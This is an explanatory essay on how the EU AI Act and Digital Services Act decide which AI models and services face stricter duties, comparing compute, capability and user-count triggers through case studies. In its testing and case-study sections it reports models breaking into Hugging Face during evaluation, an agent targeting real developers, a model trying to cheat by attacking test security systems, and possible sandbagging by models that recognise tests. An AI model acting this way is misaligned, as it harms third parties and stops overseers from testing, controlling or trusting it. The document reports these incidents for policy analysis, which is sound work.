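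If the dialogues fail, the AI Office can demand information or access to a model, require the provider to reduce risks, and in serious cases ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined just for refusing a request or giving misleading answers, as a lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web.

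These powers matter in practice. The EU spent months asking for access to Claude Mythos before Anthropic agreed in June 2026, when the Commission could not yet compel access. But the AI Office is still small for the job. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 people, while Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies.

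The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

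Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* has more detail from an interview with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen didn't name the companies but said some providers received no safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

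The requests followed several hacking incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

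In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. According to Uuk, it asked how many there had been, whether they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report from early December that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

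The incidents happened during tests, so the damage didn't depend on the number of customers, and a user count would have been a poor way to find the models responsible. A compute threshold can identify a model at that stage, but it doesn't settle whether the Act's duties cover what happens in a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised that question in October. The Act exempts research, and lawyers disputed whether it applied to the two cases, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

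According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might instead argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The AI Act gives this argument some support, because it requires notice of a large model before training has finished, so some of a provider's duties begin before release. The companies could reply that reporting a planned model is a much narrower duty than being responsible for every experiment with it. If they are right, the Act can have little power over an accident that occurs before a model's release, even if the model is already in its top tier.

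## Designating a model by what it can do

Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do. A regulator could instead test the model and designate it based on the results, but would first have to decide which kind of ability to test.

### Three kinds of ability

A model's general ability is how well it does across many kinds of task, such as science questions, mathematics and programming. Its dangerous ability is how well it does one kind of harmful task, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The two often rise together, but a specialised model can be dangerous in one field and useless in most others.

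Remaining ability is what users can still get from a model once its safeguards are on, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that monitor for misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. GPT-6 Astra was better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it refused 91.5% of the hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol, so users would have had more trouble getting it to hack.

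A law could designate models by general or dangerous ability. The ability that remains after safeguards are applied is a poor trigger, because the extra duties that come with designation are partly meant to ensure strong safeguards. If safeguards exempted a model from designation, its provider would no longer have a duty to keep them.

Safeguards can also fail. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be lower, because OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as high-risk. But anyone who stole the model could run it without the filters. It therefore makes sense to test with safeguards off when deciding whether to designate a model, and with safeguards on when checking what the provider has done about the risk.

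### What Article 51 allows

The AI Act designates models mainly by their general ability. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model enters the top tier if it meets either of two conditions. The first, point (a), is that it has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to meet this condition, so a model below that threshold that matched the most advanced models would also meet it, and its provider would have to notify the Commission.

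Such a provider could easily miss this because the Act names no benchmark and sets no score. Under Recital 111, in Prighter's copy of the Act, benchmarks should supplement the compute threshold, and tools for assessing capabilities should be strong predictors of risk.

Under point (b), the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. A "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel can prompt it to do so. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions of Article 51 or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has to describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission decides whether to designate the model, but an alert could draw its attention to a small model that nobody had reported.

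For a decision under point (b), the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Prighter reproduces. Besides size, data, compute and reach, they include two that bear directly on capability:

- The kinds of input and output the model handles, and the state of the art for each kind. The Annex gives biological sequences as one example.
- Benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use.

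The Annex doesn't specify how much weight each criterion has. It also leaves open whether a model that matches the best hackers but is mediocre at everything else has "equivalent" capabilities. The reference to the state of the art for each kind of input and output suggests that excellence in one field might be enough.

Article 52 in the European Commission's edition requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in the tier, while protecting trade secrets. By early December 2026, no such list had been found, nor had any Commission decision designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. Either may exist, but without a published list, outsiders can't tell which models have the extra duties or whether the Commission has ever used point (b).

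### Turning general ability into a score

To designate models by general ability, a regulator needs a score and a threshold. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren proposed a way to set both in *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, one of the six studies for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The paper compares 33 models on four public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH level 5 has difficult math problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks.

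The next step was principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best captures how the models differ. Before applying it, Hobbhahn and colleagues put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread. A single weighted sum accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and they interpret it as general ability. With each benchmark result written as a number between 0 and 1, the formula is:

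Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator would then choose a reference model that barely qualifies for the top tier and use its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example. The table compares it with three other models from their list. The compute estimates use the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, both as published by the developers.

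| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Not published |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

A capability trigger and a compute trigger would have covered different models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold, yet it scores well above GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold and scores below GPT-4o.

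The number of models in the top tier depends heavily on the choice of reference model. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models would be in the tier, but with OpenAI's stronger o1-preview, only two would be. Statistics can rank the models, but the regulator still has to decide where the top tier begins. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that decision to the enforcement authority.

Once the four benchmarks were on the same scale, their weights were almost equal, so a plain average would give a similar ranking. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version along these lines, which companies and courts would find easier to follow.

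They suggest testing in steps to keep costs down. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The others would take GPQA-diamond and MATH, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only models that passed both would take the remaining tests, including expensive ones in which the model works as an agent that fixes software bugs or builds machine-learning programs. The percentages are illustrative, but Llama 3.1 405B would have failed the second step because it scored 35.9% on GPQA-diamond.

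### A second trigger for harmful behaviour

A general score doesn't show whether a model can help with an attack. Another of the six studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), therefore proposed safety benchmarks as a second trigger. They would test for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

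Because thorough safety tests are expensive, all general-purpose models would first get cheap tests of general ability and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model would then get the thorough tests if it exceeded the ability threshold, showed warning signs in the quick checks or was intended for use in a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis.

This would save money but partly defeat the purpose of the second trigger. Vanschoren wants to catch dangerous models that are behind the frontier in general ability. A model with modest general ability that is unusually good at hacking could pass the quick checks and never be tested for hacking. Adding a cheap hacking test to the first stage would reduce this problem.

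Some safety benchmarks also measure the ability that remains after safeguards rather than a model's underlying dangerous ability. AI Luminate, from the industry group MLCommons, gives models prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. Vanschoren notes that many models fail more than 10% of the time. A weak model can fail by giving useless instructions for a weapon, while a far more capable one can pass by refusing. The result is therefore a better measure of the provider's safeguards than of whether the model belongs in the top tier.

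Vanschoren accepts that safety benchmarks aren't yet mature. Those for hacking are fairly well developed, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. He also wants human experts to attack the models, since a fixed set of questions can miss what a determined opponent would find.

### ESM3, a specialised model

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Commission should place ESM3 in the AI Act's top tier, although its training compute is well below 10^25 FLOP.

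Their argument has four premises:

- ESM3 could make a biological attack easier. Of the seven steps from forming the intention to releasing a pathogen, they think it could help with four: designing the pathogen, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon.
- Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, so an attacker wouldn't need many resources.
- Designation would make the provider assess and reduce these risks, for example by restricting access.
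- The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider.

The first premise is uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues call their ratings subjective and haven't tested them by experiment. They also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. They reply that a tool can matter without being decisive at any one step. If it raised the chance of success at each of four steps from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all four would double, from about 6% to 13%. But if the attacker had only a 1% chance of getting the materials and laboratory needed, the overall chance would still be only about 0.13%.

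The third premise is weaker for a model that people have already downloaded, because the provider could restrict new versions but couldn't recall the existing copies.

Qureshi and colleagues also get a compute figure wrong. They write that the smallest ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens. But that model has 1.4 billion parameters, and the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. The larger figure probably belongs to the largest ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's API. The smallest version, which anyone can download, would then be well below even 10^23 FLOP, the amount that the Commission treats as one sign of a general-purpose model.

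The main legal objection is that ESM3 may not be general-purpose. Both conditions in Article 51 apply only to general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. One criterion in the Commission's guidelines is whether a model can generate language, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside the definition.

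Qureshi and colleagues reply that the guidelines aren't binding and that the Act doesn't specify whether a wide range of tasks within one field is enough for a model to count as general. ESM3, for example, can predict a protein's structure, label its function and design new proteins. They also cite recital 98, under which models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, as ESM3 does.

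Recital 98 is their best argument, but it is too broad. Read literally, it would also make a large enough weather model general-purpose if it were trained the way the recital describes, although few people would call it that.

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest a more direct test of generality, which measures a model's ability in four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They leave the regulator to set the passing score. ESM3 would probably do badly on most versions of this test, since it can't read a question or write an answer in human language.

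The objection therefore seems stronger than the case for designation under the present Act. Qureshi and colleagues concede that ESM3 doesn't appear to be meaningfully regulated now. They would prefer the Commission to designate it under point (b) and revise the guidelines, but the provider could challenge that in court. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. That would take longer but would let the Commission deal directly with the biological risk. Other possibilities are EU export controls and the proposed Biotech Act.

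### Thresholds in companies' own rules

AI companies already use dangerous capabilities to decide which models need stronger protection. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with known kinds of weapon, and the higher one covers help with novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached the higher one.

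OpenAI's top rating for hacking is "Critical". According to OpenAI, a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to receive this rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also taken full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group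 of testers at first.

This works much like designation, except that OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the consequences. The wording also requires someone to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well protected they must be. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside tester Irregular, found that Astra solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges on real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. These results don't contradict the rating, though a stricter threshold might have excluded Astra.

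### The UK's test network

The UK government's AI Security Institute has since provided independent evidence by testing models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built to be hacked. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through a range that represented a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The aim was to see whether models could find and use a route into the network by themselves, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

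The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
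| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen before in its ranges. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

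The evidence bears mainly on OpenAI's second condition, since the models carried out whole attacks on a well-protected network without help. But the network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. A real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That was the right way to test for a designation based on dangerous ability, but it means the results don't show what an ordinary user could do.

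### Late and misleading results

Testing a model can take so long that duties are triggered too late. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, but the AI Security Institute published its results three months later, after OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident in which AI agents acted against real people. It could not resume most testing until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

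The delay is avoidable. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, before its release. A law could require such a test before release and use compute to decide which models need one. But the requirement wouldn't prevent an accident during training or the test itself.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of its time, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. A failure may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or poor tools, whereas a success proves that it has the ability, at least under the test conditions. A capability threshold is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that if the regulator gets a much better result than the provider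 with the same methods, the regulator's result should count. This would help only if the regulator had the staff and equipment to repeat the tests.

Another problem is saturation, when the best models score too highly for a benchmark to tell them apart. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently published flaws. Models also beat Zero Energy the first time the institute used it. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and Vanschoren proposes the same for safety tests.

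Saturation matters less for a fixed danger threshold than for a ranking. If a law covers any model that can break into a well-protected network, the regulator doesn't need to know which of two capable models is better at it. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so if 20 models all score 99% on a test, the regulator needs a harder one to find out which of them belong in the tier.

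A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and this is the hardest problem to rule out. During the incident that led the institute to pause its tests, a Claude Mythos 5 agent reasoned that the website it was using was probably real, but still seems to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Believing it was in a test may have made the agent behave worse. Another model that suspected a test might behave better or deliberately underperform.

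Test recognition is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have noticed the trap. But a model can't break into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 just by recognising that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test could still hide an ability by failing on purpose, so a regulator would have more reason to trust a pass than a fail.

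## Which harms each trigger tracks

A capability test identifies models that could do serious damage, while a user count identifies services that affect a great many people. The better trigger depends on which harm legislators want to prevent. The EU's two laws aim to prevent different harms, even though both use the term "systemic risk".

### Systemic risk in the two laws

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares how the DSA and the AI Act differ in adapting the term "systemic risk" from financial regulation.

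| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A list of harms, with no general definition | A definition, with no list of harms |
| Source of the risk | A very large service, including how people use it | The abilities of the most advanced models |
| How the harm spreads | "Horizontally", among the users of one service | "Vertically", from a model into the products that companies build on it |
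| Effect on the EU market | Not required | Must be significant |
| When better technology appears | The service stays covered while it is large enough | An older model can drop out |

Most of the difficulty in the AI Act comes from its requirement that a risk be "specific to" the abilities of the most advanced models. If "risk" means a broad type of danger, such as hacking or disinformation, hardly anything qualifies, because older models pose those dangers too. Almost everything qualifies if the risk only has to come from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the law most likely takes a middle position: a risk counts if its probability and severity together are clearly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones.

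On that reading, a risk can be very large and still not count. Hacker and colleagues test this reading on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. One study they cite found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4, so false answers don't look like a risk specific to advanced models. But suppose people ask the weaker model a million questions a day and the better one 20 million, because they trust it more. At those rates, the weaker model would give 400,000 false answers a day and the better one 5.8 million. Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act could cover this only through a narrow argument, that an advanced model's mistakes are more convincing and so do more damage. The DSA covers false answers about elections or individuals more easily, but only if the model runs inside a designated service.

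They think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the newer law does. That seems right as a judgement on the two definitions, although the DSA's list does not apply to a service with 44 million users. Their more valuable proposal is to decide whether a model poses a systemic risk separately from whether its provider should have the top tier's duties. Legislators could then spare small firms by limiting the duties to the largest models, without implying that smaller models are safe.

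The final version of the AI Act's code of practice, from July 2025, still concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give much attention in practice to other risks, such as discrimination.

### Ordinary use and rare misuse

Some harms come from people using a product in the ordinary way. A simple model of them is:

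Expected harm = users × chance of harm per user × severity

Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot, and that each year one in 10,000 of them suffers a harm that costs €20,000 to put right. The chatbot then harms 10,000 people a year, at a total cost of €200 million. With only 10,000 users, it would harm about one person a year, at a cost of €20,000. The expected harm falls in proportion to the number of users.

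An attack with a biological weapon needs only one group that is both capable and hostile. Suppose k such groups exist, each has a chance a of getting access to the model, and each group with access has a chance b of carrying out an attack within a year. If the groups act independently, then:

Chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − a × b)^k

The table uses invented figures, with five groups and a 10% chance that a group with access carries out an attack.

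| Who can use the model | Users | Chance that a given group gets access | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 100 million | 100% | 41% |
| The first 10,000 people to sign up, without checks | 10,000 | 90% | 38% |
| Staff of organisations that the developer has vetted | 10,000 | 5% | 2.5% |

Cutting the number of users from 100 million to 10,000 barely lowers the risk if the hostile groups are among those who try hardest to get access. They could sign up early, buy someone else's account or steal one. If the developer instead chose the 10,000 users by lottery, and each group had only one entry, the chance of an attack would fall to about one in 20,000. So the number of users matters much less here than how the developer selects them, which a user count doesn't measure.

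### An argument for matching triggers to harms

These models suggest a neat division of labour, in which reach tracks common harms and capability tracks catastrophic ones. The argument for it has three premises:

- Common harms come from ordinary use and add up person by person, so a service with more users does more harm.
- A catastrophe takes a rare ability, and one hostile actor with access to that ability is enough.
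- Regulators can measure reach and capability early enough, and set the thresholds well enough, for the extra duties to prevent some of the harm.

Five recent cases support the first two premises fairly well but cause more trouble for the third.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children's media use, 72% of US teenagers had used one at least once. Character.AI, one of the best-known services, had around 20 million monthly users worldwide that year. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters.

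A user threshold can miss this harm, even though it comes from ordinary use, because the chance of harm per user varies a great deal between services. Even if all of Character.AI's users had lived in the EU, it would have had less than half the number needed for the DSA's top tier. If one in 10,000 of a companion service's 20 million users came to serious harm, that would be 2,000 people. A video site with 60 million users and a risk of one in 100,000 would harm 600, but only the video site would have the extra duties.

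A lower threshold would work better. China's draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities would easily have covered a service of this size. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, has no user threshold and applies based on what the product does.

A compute or capability trigger would have been little help with companion chatbots. Models could keep a lonely teenager talking long before they could break into a well-protected network. A companion company can also build on another developer's model, and the AI Act's top tier would then put the duties on that developer, not on the company that designs the characters.

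The DSA's duties suit the problem once they apply. A designated service has to assess risks to minors and to mental well-being, and the Commission enforces this duty for harms that arise in everyday use. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, for example, the European Commission objects to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommendations. ChatGPT will have the same duties from January 2027, though it is unclear whether they cover conversations in which it doesn't search the web.

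### Grok's images on X

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. By their conservative estimate, at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women.

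The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 images and found 101 sexualised images of children. From this it estimated a total of more than 23,000 in less than two weeks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives that figure as a minimum, but chance variation in the sample alone could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, though even the low end would be very large for such a short period.

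The Commission had already designated X as a very large online platform in April 2023 because of its user count, so X had to assess its risks, including those of major new features. Yet Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

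According to IT-Online, the Commission had already sent X questions about Grok in September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts the chatbot had made that summer. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, which covers whether X sent it a risk report on Grok before deployment, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission saw no need for immediate action because X had been trying to fix its filters. More than ten months later, Vergnolle still described the case as unfinished.

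So the trigger worked, but the duties didn't prevent the harm. They might have if X had followed them, since a serious assessment of an image editor with a public account would surely have covered nudity.

The case also complicates the simple model of ordinary use. Grok's output grew about fourteenfold in nine days, and X's audience can't have grown nearly that much. Users became more likely to make such images after Musk drew attention to the feature by posting a picture of himself in a bikini. A half-yearly user count wouldn't show this change. Most of the victims were the people in the photographs, who needn't have used Grok or X.

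A training-compute threshold would also have identified xAI, because Epoch AI had put Grok-3 above 10^26 FLOP. But undressing people in photographs doesn't require a frontier model, as Hacker and colleagues note. This harm also isn't among the four main risks in the code of practice, so a provider could have followed the code carefully while concentrating on weapons and hacking.

X's own restrictions also left a gap. Conger and colleagues found that they didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Those products may have been too small for the DSA's top tier, but the EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026, has no user threshold. Vergnolle wonders whether enforcing the existing rules would have been better than adding another. She has a point about X, but the DSA's extra duties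 would never have applied to a small nudification app.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of a dangerous model with few users. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking, so a regulator who took its low reach as a sign of low risk would have been wrong.

A compute threshold would very probably have covered Anthropic's Mythos before release. Meta used nearly four times the EU's threshold to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama in 2024. Mythos was far more capable, and it is hard to see how Anthropic could have trained it with less compute than the threshold. A hacking test would also have covered Mythos, but somewhat later, once the model was good enough to test.

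It is less certain whether the duties would have helped, because Anthropic had already taken the most important precaution on its own initiative. In the model of rare misuse, selecting the users reduces the chance that a hostile group gets access. The duty to protect a model against theft reduces it further, and designation also lets someone outside the company check whether the precautions are good enough. This outside check was mostly missing in spring 2026, when the Commission was still asking for access and couldn't yet compel it.

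### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two OpenAI models intruded on the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026). OpenAI attributed the incident to pre-release models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026), but Stan names the company's flagship, Sol, as one of the two, so at least one of them had no public users. Counting users would not have helped, because nobody was using the models in the ordinary sense.

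There was no hostile outsider either, so the model of rare misuse doesn't fit. The risk came from what the models could do, how often OpenAI ran them and how well it contained them. If each test had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of ending in an intrusion, 5,000 tests would have a 39% chance of producing at least one. This resembles the formula for ordinary use, but with test runs counted instead of people.

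A capability trigger works poorly here because the harm happened during the test that would lead to designation. Only compute, which a developer knows in advance, could have put the models in the top tier before the test. Even then, the top-tier duties might not have helped. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, 12 days before the Commission could enforce those duties, and lawyers still dispute whether they cover internal testing. If they do, the most useful duty would be to assess how a model might escape from a test and to strengthen the test environment before running it.

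### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights are on Hugging Face, which lets others run the model independently. According to the launch post on Kimi's website, the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

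Moonshot can count the users of its own app and API, but it can't count people who use copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro elsewhere. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters and notes that even a heavily compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a single consumer graphics card. Most people will therefore use it through companies with large servers, and a regulator could ask those companies for their user numbers. That might give a decent estimate of harm from ordinary use, but it would miss a hostile group running the model on its own servers, because such a group wouldn't report itself.

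A compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably have covered the model before release, when no one outside the company had a copy. 问舟 puts its active parameters at about 104 billion, so at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training would pass the threshold after roughly 16 trillion tokens. Meta was already training models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Moonshot also used a large amount of reinforcement learning, which adds compute.

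A capability test is trickier. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. That was a sensible precaution, but it could also bring the model below a regulatory threshold for hacking ability. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can train the model further and may be able to restore some of the lost ability. A regulator would need to test the model both before the reduction and after an attempt to reverse it.

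Timing matters more for this case than for the other four. The duties to test a model and reduce its risks could have helped before 4 November, and only 11 days passed between the announcement and the release of the weights. Afterwards the Commission could have asked Moonshot to withdraw the model from the EU market, but copies would have remained on other people's servers.

Open models also limit how long a closed model's restrictions can work. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases had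 similar lags, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

If dangerous abilities spread as quickly as general ones, a developer that gives a model only to vetted users gains a few months before hostile groups can download something similar. The delay could be longer, because Raschka's index doesn't measure hacking or biology separately, it leaves out closed models that were never public, and some developers reduce dangerous abilities, as Moonshot did. Still, a few months is little time for a regulator that took ten months to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine.

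### Harms that neither trigger finds

A weak, little-used model can still do serious damage if people rely on it for an important decision. Suppose a regional hospital uses an old model to set the order in which doctors see 3,000 emergency patients, and the model wrongly sends 1% of them to the back of the queue, putting 30 people in danger. The hospital is far below any user threshold, and the model was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP and would fail every test of advanced capability. The patients may not count as users, because only the staff type into the system.

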